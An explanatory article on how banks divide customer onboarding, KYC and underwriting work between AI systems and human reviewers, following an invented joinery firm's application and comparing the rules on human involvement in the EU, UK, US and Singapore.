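# Where AI may act alone and where a person must approve in customer onboarding, KYC and underwriting

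## The steps in a customer file and the ways a person can be involved

Customer onboarding is how a bank, lender or insurer takes on a new customer. It often has two parts. In the first, the firm establishes who the customer is and what risk of financial crime they carry. The industry calls these checks KYC, for "know your customer". The second part is underwriting, in which the firm decides whether to lend to or insure an applicant, and on what terms. Someone who opens a savings account goes through only the first part, while a business that wants to borrow goes through both.

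Customer due diligence is the part of KYC that the law requires. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the worldwide standard. FATF (2012, amended up to 2025) lists four measures. The firm must identify the customer and verify that identity from reliable, independent sources. It must take reasonable steps to do the same for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. It must understand what the relationship is for, and it must monitor the relationship once it begins. If the firm cannot complete these measures, it must not open the account. Higher-risk customers get additional checks, known as enhanced due diligence.

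This work is expensive, which is one reason firms automate it. Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, cite an industry estimate that KYC and due diligence make up about two-thirds of what firms spend on fighting financial crime. Software has long done parts of the work. AI systems can now do more of it, so each firm has to set a delegation boundary, which separates what the AI may do alone from what a person must approve.

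### One application, step by step

Alder Joinery, an invented company that builds fitted kitchens, applies to a bank for a business account and a loan of 50,000 (pounds, euros or dollars). Two of its three owners live near the workshop. The third, Daniel Costa, lives abroad and holds his 30% through a small holding company in the same country. The bank's file on Alder goes through twelve steps.

1. Document capture. The owners upload passports, company papers, accounts and bank statements. Software reads the images and turns them into fields such as name, date of birth and turnover.
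2. Identity check. The bank tests whether each passport is genuine and whether its photograph matches the person holding it. When the applicant is at home with a phone, the bank also needs to know that a live person is in front of the camera. *Agentic AI Microservice Framework for Deepfake and Document Fraud Detection* (2024) counts this liveness test and a check for deepfakes among the tasks that AI agents can coordinate.
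3. Company registry lookup. The public register shows whether Alder exists, who its directors are and whether its filings are up to date.
4. Tracing of owners. The register names two of the owners, but in place of the third it names a holding company. The bank has to look behind that company to find Costa. A draft EU rule, AMLA's *Article 10 Reasonable measures for verification of the beneficial owner* (2026), includes a search of public registers among the ways to verify such an owner. (AMLA is the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority.)
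5. Screening for sanctions and political office. The bank compares every name with lists of people it may not deal with, and with lists of people who hold or have held prominent public functions. FATF's rules on the latter also reach their families and close associates. Political office does not bar a customer, though it can bring extra checks and a senior manager's approval.
6. Search for adverse news. The bank looks for public reports that link the owners to fraud, corruption or other crime. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, explain why this is hard: a common name may match thousands of people, and spellings vary between languages. There are a lot of Daniel Costas.
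7. Risk rating. The bank combines what it has found into a rating, typically low, medium or high. The explanatory note in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, a copy of the standard from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, gives examples of higher risk. They include non-resident customers and ownership structures that look excessively complex for the business. Alder itself is resident, but a cautious bank may well raise the rating because of Costa and his holding company.
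8. Account decision. The bank opens the account, refuses it or asks for more information.
9. Affordability calculation. The bank works out whether Alder's cash flow would cover the repayments. Open Risk Manual's *SME Credit Risk Analysis*, a wiki entry on lending to small and medium-sized firms, includes the ability to repay under adverse events, such as a bad year for kitchens.
10. Credit score. A model estimates how likely Alder is to default.
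11. Loan decision and pricing. The bank approves the loan, refuses it or offers a different one, and sets the interest rate and any security.
12. Notice to the applicant. The bank tells Alder the outcome and, in some cases, the reasons.

At the last step, the two halves of the file have different rules on what the applicant can be told. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit (an "adverse action") must give specific reasons that match the factors it used. A bank that has reported a suspicion of money laundering to the authorities must keep the report secret, because a warning could help the launderer. An honest applicant who would get a full explanation for a refused loan may therefore get almost none for a refused account.

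Straight-through processing means that a file goes from upload to notice with no person involved. A referral takes the file off the automated path and sends it to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around AI agents, gives typical triggers for such a pause: sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or confidence below a threshold.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes how this split worked in a KYC system for a consumer credit product. Each case ended in a recommendation to pass, refer or reject. Roughly four in five cases were decided the same day without human review, and the rest joined a queue for human review and were finished within a week. Under the earlier manual process, the median for all cases was two to three days. The typical customer therefore got a faster decision, but some referred customers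 may have waited longer than before. The figures come from the system's own developers, so they are best read as an illustration. Alder would probably be referred because it has a foreign holding company.

### Gather, assess, recommend, decide

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists uses of AI in finance, including tracing ultimate owners, screening for sanctions and assessing customer risk. A bank that "uses AI for screening" may have handed over some of that work or all of it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), writing about automation in general, divided the functions a machine can perform into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A slightly different division is more useful for a customer file, in which an AI can gather, assess, recommend or decide. These roles apply within each step, so a bank can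 let the AI decide at document capture but only gather information for the loan decision.

Suppose Costa's name resembles an entry on a sanctions list. An AI that gathers information puts the list entry beside his passport details. An AI that assesses reports that these are probably two different men, because their birth dates are eleven years apart. An AI that recommends proposes closing the alert and waits for a person to decide. An AI that decides closes the alert itself, and the file moves on to the news search.

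Closing the alert is a decision about the customer, though few people would think of it as one. If nobody reopens the alert later, the AI has settled the question of whether Costa is under sanctions. A risk rating is formally an assessment, but it can have the same effect. If a "low" rating sends the file down a path where no person will look at it, the rating largely determines the outcome. To find out which function an AI has, it helps to ask what will happen to the file if no person does anything more.

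*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system's design lets it operate without user involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from the system's capability. For example, a bank can make an excellent screening model wait for approval at every alert, and let a mediocre document reader run alone if misread fields are noticed quickly and are easy to fix.

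### Rules, scores and agents

The workflow uses several kinds of AI alongside software that is not AI, such as fixed rules. A fixed rule, such as asking for another passport if the first has expired, always gives the same answer to the same facts. Anyone can read the rule and check that the software followed it, but criminals can work it out too. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023) notes that launderers find thresholds set by people easy to understand and get around. It also cites a belief that more than 98% of the alerts from rule-based monitoring are false alarms, though this figure is somewhat dated and mainly concerns payments.

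A statistical score is an estimate from a model trained on past cases, such as a 4% chance that Alder will default. Somebody must choose a cut-off to turn the score into an approval or a refusal. Lenders have long relied on such scores. The European Banking Authority, in published feedback on its *Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring*, accepted scorecards and similar automatic models for small loans, subject to conditions.

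An AI agent plans several steps and uses software tools to carry them out, and is usually built around a large language model. Chernakov and colleagues' news-screening agent searches the web for a name and reads the top ten results. It scores each document from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to concern the right person, how negative it is and how risky the reported activity is. It then writes an overall score with a justification. Fixed rules could not read newspapers like this, but how the agent reaches an answer is also harder to predict and check. Builders often restrict agents for that reason. Guda and colleagues ran theirs in a set order, and Axelsen and colleagues, who built a prototype with a Danish fintech firm, put the fixed checks first and gave each agent a narrow role.

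### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

When the bank decides whether to open the account, it can refuse Alder although the company is honest, or accept it although it is a front for drug money. A wrongly refused company may struggle to pay its staff or take payments, while the bank loses one modest customer. A wrongly accepted front harms people outside the bank and exposes the bank to action by its regulator. With the same evidence, a stricter bank accepts fewer fronts but refuses more honest companies. Better evidence can reduce both errors.

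A bank can also wrongly approve or refuse a loan, but a bad loan is much easier to manage than a false clearance in KYC. If Alder defaults, the bank loses at most the 50,000, the interest and the cost of trying to collect the debt. The bank expects some borrowers to default and charges all of them a little more to cover the loss. It also finds out when a borrower defaults, because the payments stop.

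None of this holds for a false clearance. The money that flows through an account can be many times its highest balance, and a fine has no fixed relation to the fees the bank earned. A bank cannot lawfully accept a known launderer, even at a higher price. The customer doesn't fall behind on anything, and a competent launderer looks like a good client. If the bank becomes suspicious and files a report, it may never learn whether it was right. Axelsen and colleagues cite Danish figures for 2023, when firms filed more than 80,000 such reports and fewer than half received any follow-up. They also cite an estimate that authorities worldwide seize less than 1% of illicit funds.

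This matters for automation because models, like loan officers, improve through feedback on their mistakes. Credit teams find out about many of their wrong approvals, but KYC teams find out about few of theirs. Neither finds out about most of its wrong refusals, because a refused applicant has no chance to show that the refusal was a mistake.

### Four places for a person

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that the phrase "a human in the loop" covers many positions, each with different information. Someone who approves a plan, for instance, cannot catch a wrong detail in its execution. In a customer file, a person can approve a decision before it takes effect, watch the system and stop it if necessary, check a sample of decisions afterwards, or hear appeals.

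Approval in advance is called sign-off. An analyst looks at Costa's alert and agrees to close it, or overrides the AI and keeps it open. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of control the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. The analyst can do a substantive review if her screen shows both birth dates, but hardly more than a ceremonial one if it shows only the words "recommend: clear" and a button.

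A supervisor watching the system sees the flow of cases. If the AI closed 90% of sanctions alerts last week and 99% today, she can halt it and find out why. She would probably not notice a single mistake about Costa. Still, some version of this role becomes hard to avoid as agents take on longer chains of action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in such a chain, and calls for human decisions at points chosen according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

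Checking samples means that a person reworks some of the files after the AI has finished them. The sample has to include files that raised no alarm. If it doesn't, the bank learns how many of its alarms were false but not what it missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of sampling for agents that write software, and the same reasoning applies to customer files. It also points out that a check after an irreversible step can only document the result. The bank can close Alder's account next month, but it may not get the 50,000 back, and it cannot recall dirty money that has already moved on.

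Appeals bring in a person when an applicant disputes the outcome. They take little staff time, since staff review only contested cases, and they can correct a wrongful refusal that sampling missed. Alder may appeal if the bank turns it down, but appeals won't catch wrongful approvals, because a launderer has no reason to contest being accepted. Even an honest applicant has little to argue against when the refusal is based on a suspicion that the bank is not allowed to disclose.

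## Legal and supervisory texts: which decisions are reserved for a person

The laws of the EU, the UK, the US and Singapore allow most of the steps in Alder's file to run without a person. They usually specify what the bank must find out and what it must be able to explain, and let the bank choose who or what does the work. A few statutes also require a person to be involved in a particular decision. The broadest of these requirements is an EU rule on opening accounts, which takes effect in July 2027. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what it means.

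### The EU rule on accepting customers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) sets anti-money-laundering rules that bind firms directly in every member state. It applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Until then, they follow national laws based on an older EU directive.

Article 76(5) of the regulation allows firms to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, on three conditions:

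- The system may process only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence.
- Certain decisions must be "subject to meaningful human intervention", so that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and may challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspected money laundering.

The second condition covers any decision to enter, refuse or maintain a business relationship, or to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction. It also covers any decision to increase or decrease due diligence.

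The list of decisions reserved for a person therefore includes acceptances as well as refusals. This is unusual, since most rules on automated decisions protect people who receive an unfavourable decision. But if the rule covered only refusals, AI could accept customers without human approval, and appeals would not catch wrongful acceptances because accepted customers have no reason to complain.

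In Alder's file, the condition clearly applies to the account decision. It also applies to the risk rating if Costa's holding company causes the rating to move Alder from standard to enhanced due diligence. The wording does not cover a rating that neither increases nor decreases the checks. That may matter little at onboarding, because the condition still covers the account decision that follows. It matters more later, when software re-rates thousands of existing customers overnight and changes the checks for only some of them.

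It is less clear whether the condition applies to the loan. If Alder already has an account, a decision to lend is not a decision to enter a relationship. But a lender that offers only loans takes on the customer by approving the loan, so the condition, read literally, would cover even a refusal on purely financial grounds. The better reading is probably that it covers only the anti-money-laundering side of the decision, since that is the subject of the regulation, but that limit isn't explicit in the text.

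The first condition causes a separate difficulty for a bank that wants one AI agent to handle the whole file. The agent may use only due diligence data when it decides whether to accept Alder, so it can't add whatever the credit team has bought from data brokers. Article 76(4) also prohibits using personal data gathered under the regulation for commercial purposes, and pricing a loan looks like one. A bank can collect the same passport or bank statement separately for lending, on a proper legal basis, but it still has to track which data it holds for which purpose, and that is difficult when one agent has access to everything.

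### Must a person take part in every decision?

"Subject to meaningful human intervention" can mean that a person must take part in each listed decision before it takes effect, or that a person must be able to step in, for example when the system flags a case or the customer objects. Under the first reading, a bank with 800 straightforward applications a day would need about 27 hours of staff time daily to spend two minutes on each, and two minutes may be too short for the review to count as meaningful. Under the second, the bank could open all 800 accounts without anyone reviewing the applications. The consumer-credit system that Guda and colleagues describe, which decided about four in five cases without human review, would fit only the second reading.

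Several features of the text support reading it as requiring a person in every decision. The condition applies to "any decision" of the listed kinds, and the intervention has to ensure that "such a decision" is accurate and appropriate, which a power to intervene can't do in cases where nobody uses it. The third condition already gives the customer a right to challenge a decision, so the second would add little if it meant only a review on request. Such a review would also be almost no use for acceptances, because accepted customers have little reason to request one.

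The regulation's wording on information sharing supports the same reading. Article 75, which covers partnerships in which firms share information about risky customers, lets them share AI output only if the process was subject to "adequate human oversight". Oversight can mean supervision of a system as a whole, but for decisions about customers the regulation uses a different word, intervention.

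The looser reading also has support. Recital 150, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, says that firms should be able to adopt processes that enable automated individual decision-making as set out in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under that article, a person can obtain human intervention after an automated decision. If a human had to take part in every acceptance and refusal, little automated decision-making would be left for the recital to permit. In ordinary legal English, a decision that is "subject to appeal" is also one that somebody may appeal, whether or not anyone does.

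But the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot override an article. Under the same recital, the regulation's safeguards apply in addition to those of data protection law, which suggests that Article 76(5) requires more than that law does. On balance, the stricter reading fits the text better. The case for it is strongest for refusals and weakest for low-risk acceptances, where the burden of human review is heaviest and the benefit of each review is smallest.

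Guidance could settle this, but AMLA does not appear to have said which reading it favours. The regulation requires AMLA to write guidelines or technical standards on many subjects, but Article 76 contains no such requirement. AMLA's work on related subjects helps only a little. A&L Goodbody's *AMLA consults on draft RTS on CDD measures and triggers* describes draft standards on due diligence, which AMLA had to submit to the European Commission by 10 July 2026. CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* reports that AMLA published draft guidelines on monitoring existing customers in June 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, that draft accepts manual, automated and semi-automated monitoring and sets expectations for how firms escalate the results. Software may therefore monitor transactions under that draft, but this does little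 to settle who must decide to close an account.

Article 18 allows a bank to outsource due diligence tasks, but not the decision on a customer's risk profile or the decision to enter the relationship. The rule governs which firm decides, so a bank does not break it by running its own model. A bank that buys ratings from a vendor and adopts each one automatically is in a weaker position, because it is hard to say what the bank itself has decided.

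People must also approve the rules that the system follows. The European Union's regulation requires the bank's management body to approve the bank's internal policies and its business-wide assessment of money-laundering risk. The bank must identify and assess the risks of a new technology before introducing it. The compliance officer is responsible for reporting suspicions to the authorities. So even a bank that adopts the looser reading needs people to decide in advance what its AI should treat as low risk.

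### The steps that lead up to the decision

For the earlier steps in the file, the regulation prescribes results, and the bank must record what it did and its justification for each decision. These duties do not require a person to read the passport or search the company register.

The identity check can also run unattended. The European Banking Authority's 2022 guidelines on remote onboarding set conditions, such as a liveness test, for checks in which the applicant deals with no employee. If the image is too poor to verify the applicant's identity, the firm should stop and restart the check or send the applicant to a face-to-face one. A face match uses biometric data, which the GDPR specially protects, so a bank needs a stronger legal basis to refuse someone automatically because of a failed match than for most other automated refusals.

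A program that only multiplies shareholdings can miss a beneficial owner. Under the regulation, anyone who holds at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, is an owner, and an indirect share is calculated by multiplying the holdings along the chain. If Costa owns all of the holding company that owns 30% of Alder, his share is 30%. If he owned 80% of it, his share would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, just under the threshold. But Article 54 has a separate rule for chains that combine ownership with control. With 80%, Costa would control the holding company, which holds more than 25% of Alder, so he would still count as a beneficial owner. An AI may work this out alone, but if it stops at the multiplication, the bank has failed to identify an owner, and the law does not excuse the bank because software made the mistake.

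The bank must verify whether the customer or its owners are on a sanctions list and whether a listed person controls the company or owns more than half of it. The text does not require a person to close alerts. Under the stricter reading of Article 76(5), a person must take part in the decision to accept Alder, but the AI may already have closed the alert about Costa, and the reviewer may never see it. Since human intervention is supposed to ensure an accurate decision, the reviewer probably must be able to see and reopen such alerts.

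When a bank processes data on criminal convictions and offences, Article 76(3) requires procedures that can distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. An AI searching the news about Costa would therefore need to keep track of whether each article reports an accusation, a trial or a verdict. Reducing ten articles to a single "negative" score would lose that distinction.

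### When a senior manager must approve

The regulation most clearly requires human approval for particular kinds of customer. Under Article 42, the bank must obtain senior management's approval before it starts or continues a relationship with a politically exposed person (someone in a prominent public function). Article 46 extends the rule to their family members and known close associates.

Senior management must also approve new correspondent relationships, in which one bank handles payments for another, with institutions outside the EU. The same rule applies to customers from outside the EU who are applying for residence rights in return for an investment. For other high-risk customers, senior management approval is one of several measures the bank may choose. If Alder's rating goes up only because of Costa's foreign holding company, the bank can ask for more information about the source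 of his money instead of sending the file to a senior manager.

If Costa is a deputy minister's brother, an AI can detect the connection, collect evidence about his wealth and prepare the file, but it cannot give the approval. The older EU directive defines senior management as an officer or employee who understands the firm's money-laundering risk and is senior enough to make decisions that affect it. The approver need not sit on the board, so a head of compliance with proper authority qualifies, but a junior analyst does not.

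The duty changes when the customer leaves political office. For at least 12 months afterward, the bank must keep managing the risk with one or more enhanced measures, and senior approval is one option. A workflow that treats "politically exposed" as a yes or no will get some of these cases wrong.

The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) anti-money-laundering notice for banks impose a similar duty. US banking agencies, by contrast, stated in 2020 that no rule requires banks to take unique additional steps for every politically exposed person, although private banking accounts for senior foreign political figures do require closer scrutiny. An AI might therefore be able to open an account alone in New York that would need a senior manager's approval in Paris.

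### Automated decisions about individuals

Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle. An organisation may not subject a person to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

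An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. So an automated loan refusal can be lawful without a person approving it first, as long as a real review is available afterwards.

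The GDPR protects individuals, not companies, so Article 22 doesn't apply if Alder seeks a loan in its own name and a model assesses only its turnover and debts. It may apply if the bank also scores the two local owners because they will guarantee the loan personally. A sole trader who builds the same kitchens gets the full protection. Article 76(5) of the anti-money-laundering regulation refers to customers, which can include companies. Because it is in a chapter on data protection, someone might argue that it applies only when personal data is involved, but a company's file nearly always contains some about its owners. EU law may therefore require a person to be involved in the decision on Alder's account but not in the decision on its 50,000 loan.

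### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Many lenders buy a credit score from another firm and leave the final decision to an employee. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice considered whether Article 22 still applies to this process. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how it had scored her. According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, SCHUFA had only produced the score, and a bank employee had made the decision.

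The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. Without this interpretation, there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency could have said that it decided nothing and the bank that it did not know how the score worked.

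Having a person at the end of a bank's workflow does not necessarily mean that no automated decision was made earlier. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a legal commentary, argues that a decision is not automated where relevant human intervention takes place. That is compatible with the ruling only if the intervention carries real weight. The court set no numerical threshold for this. An employee who follows the score in 98% of cases may be approving it without real review, or the score may be good. To tell which, one would have to look at what the employee examined and what happened when other evidence contradicted the score.

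The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that rates customers for financial crime risk. If a bank refuses nearly everyone the vendor rates as high risk, the vendor's rating may itself count as the decision. But the court was ruling on credit scores and has not said how far the principle extends.

The second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), concerns the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, quoted by CIPL (2024), a policy centre with industry members. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be adequate. It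 might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

Human review does not make up for a missing explanation, because an employee cannot sensibly disagree with a low score if the bank cannot find out which facts produced it. Regulators have begun to act on such failures. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) reports a €492,000 fine on a company that could not adequately explain its automated rejections.

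In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of a wider package on digital law. The new wording would list the situations in which an organisation may take a solely automated decision. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Lenders that rely on the contract exception would then no longer face the objection that they could have hired more loan officers. The proposal would not affect Article 76(5), which sets its own condition for accepting and refusing customers.

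### What makes human involvement meaningful

Neither the GDPR nor the anti-money-laundering regulation defines meaningful human intervention. The most widely used test comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, human review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone routinely apply the machine's result.

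An Amsterdam appeal court applied this idea in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that, on the evidence, their role had been little more than symbolic, and it treated the closures as automated decisions. A bank that closes accounts after a fraud alert is in a similar situation. It needs evidence of what its reviewers did, since Uber did not persuade the court merely by having a review team.

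The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has tried to turn the test into something firms can put into practice. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on guidelines, research, court decisions and its own staff's experience. It quotes scholars who say the exact meaning of "meaningful" is a complicated question and precedents are scarce. Their caution is justified, because no court has said how many minutes a review must last or how many cases one analyst may handle in a day.

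Some of what the test requires is still fairly clear in Alder's case. The analyst must be able to refuse the account or ask for more documents without permission from the team that wants the customer. She must see the ownership chain, the closed sanctions alert and the news articles, as well as the AI's summary of them. She also needs enough time to read them, so a bank that gives her the right to refuse but sets a target of 60 files an hour does not meet the requirement in practice.

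### The AI Act and consumer credit

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. Point 5 of Annex III classes two uses in this field as high-risk: evaluating a natural person's creditworthiness, including credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. The list does not cover a model that assesses only Alder's accounts or one that prices motor or home insurance.

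The credit entry has an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. It covers a tool that looks for forged payslips in a loan application, even though the tool's findings affect the loan. Most KYC systems do not need the exception, because estimating the risk of money laundering is not evaluating whether somebody can repay. The Act's high-risk category for biometric identification also excludes face matching that only confirms that applicants are who they claim to be. The Act's strictest rules therefore apply to AI that decides whether an individual gets a loan, but largely not to AI that decides whom a bank accepts as a customer.

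The legal note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, which include managing risks, governing data quality, keeping logs, ensuring accuracy and enabling human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the bank that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

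None of this requires a person to approve every loan. A supervisor who watches a credit model's decisions and can reverse or halt them may satisfy Article 14. The Act's rule that two people must separately verify a result applies to remote biometric identification, not to credit. Banks must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use high-risk credit or insurance systems. The law firm DLA Piper notes that this assessment must describe how human oversight will work.

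These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer may request human intervention. That includes a clear explanation, a chance to express a view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The right applies when the assessment "involves" automated processing, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on it. A lender can therefore owe the applicant a review even if a loan officer took part in the decision. The directive does not require a person to make the first decision, but the lender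 must have people available to reconsider it.

### The UK's more permissive approach

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed the rules on automated decisions. For most personal data, the new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026, allow significant decisions to be made solely by automated means, subject to safeguards. The earlier rules generally prohibited this. A bank that makes such a decision must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

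Unlike the EU's text, the Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. If an analyst confirms an AI's risk profile without checking what it is based on, the bank has little protection against the decision being treated as solely automated.

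The stricter rules still apply to specially protected data, including biometric data that identifies a person. If a failed face match leads to a fully automated refusal, the bank needs explicit consent or must show both a contractual or legal need and a substantial public interest. Having a person check failed matches is often simpler.

The UK has no equivalent of Article 76(5). A British bank may accept a low-risk customer automatically if its checks meet the Money Laundering Regulations and it can show that they suit the risk. From July 2027, a bank that operates in London and Dublin may therefore need two workflows, or one that follows the stricter law in both places.

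### The US: reasons for the applicant, no reserved decision

US credit law has no general rule that a person must decide or review a loan application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, do require lenders to give specific reasons for denying credit. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards.

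Congress passed the Act in the 1970s to combat discrimination by lenders, when loan officers' prejudice was a large part of the problem, so requiring a loan officer to make every decision would hardly have helped. Regulation B even lets lenders use an applicant's age somewhat more freely in statistically sound scoring systems than in human judgment, although they may not count old age against an applicant in either. Requiring lenders to give reasons serves the law's purposes better because it makes discrimination harder to hide and shows applicants what to correct or improve.

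The official commentary on Regulation B provides for automated refusals. If a system automatically rejects an application because of a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that factor. When a person makes the decision, the reasons given must relate to what that person actually reviewed. If a model made the decision and a reviewer added a plausible explanation, the lender would be in breach, even if the reviewer had read the file carefully.

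Alder would have rights here too, because the Act covers business credit. If Alder's revenue was $1 million or less in the previous year, the lender must either give it reasons or tell it that it is entitled to them. A larger business has to ask for written reasons within 60 days.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, applied these duties to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest box on the bureau's sample form is not enough if the real reason is more specific. If a lender cuts somebody's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, apparently not including these two. Lenders would have to give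 specific reasons even without the circulars, because the statute and the regulation require it.

Federal bank supervisors address AI through guidance on managing models. Their 2011 guidance asked banks to validate and monitor models and to have competent people independent of the developers challenge them. It called for human judgment about the model, but not for a person to take part in each decision. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. An agent that reads the file and recommends a decision is therefore subject only to the general duty of sound risk management, while a traditional credit score is covered by a detailed supervisory framework.

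US anti-money-laundering rules require procedures that let a bank form a reasonable belief that it knows who its customer is, but they do not require an employee to form that belief case by case.

Some states have gone further than the federal government:

- Colorado's AI law of 2024, as first enacted, promised people an appeal against an adverse decision on credit or insurance, with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed the law in 2025 and has since rewritten it, so the original text is now a guide to the approach and no longer to the duty.
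- California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, with compliance due by 1 January 2027, contain a useful definition. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover lending, but the underlying statute exempts data that federal financial privacy law already governs, which takes out much of what banks hold.
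- About half of the states have adopted a model bulletin on AI from the association of state insurance regulators. It expects insurers to have a written programme for governing AI and does not require a person to decide each application. New York's regulator also expects insurers to disclose the specific information behind an adverse underwriting decision.

Since 2025, a California law has required a physician or another qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer denies treatment as medically unnecessary. Neither California nor Congress has enacted a similar general rule requiring a person to decide whether someone gets a loan or a life insurance policy.

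### Singapore's guidelines of October 2026

On 7 October 2026 MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that this includes generative AI and AI agents. Breaching the guidelines is not itself an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when assessing its risk management.

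Under the guidelines, a firm should assess each use of AI and match the controls to the risk. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, the factors include the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the firm has given the system. Basic policies are enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny and stronger controls because they can unfairly deny people access to financial services.

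This makes the choice of what to delegate to AI part of the risk assessment. If a bank lets a credit model decide alone instead of recommending, the risk goes up and the bank must add controls elsewhere, such as more testing or monitoring. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* lists human oversight among the controls, alongside data governance, cybersecurity and change management. Press accounts mention no decision that always needs human approval. A bank could therefore justify approving a small loan automatically, but it has to make the case and keep it up to date.

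MAS published draft guidelines in November 2025 with a proposed transition of 12 months, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The final version keeps that period for governance, inventories and risk assessment, which firms must have in place from 7 October 2027. For the controls on the AI systems themselves and the skilled staff to run them, The Business Times gives a date of 7 October 2028, while The Straits Times gives 8 October. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, so the rules for the most autonomous systems are the least settled.

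Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explains that the guidelines complement MAS's earlier principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Those principles ask firms to tell customers, on request, which data an AI-driven decision used and how the data affected it.

### The steps compared

In the table, "no person required" means that no general rule requires a person to be involved in individual cases. The bank remains responsible for the result everywhere. The EU entries on due diligence describe the rules that apply from 10 July 2027.

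| Step | EU | UK | US | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document capture and registry lookup | No person required | No person required | No person required | No person required |
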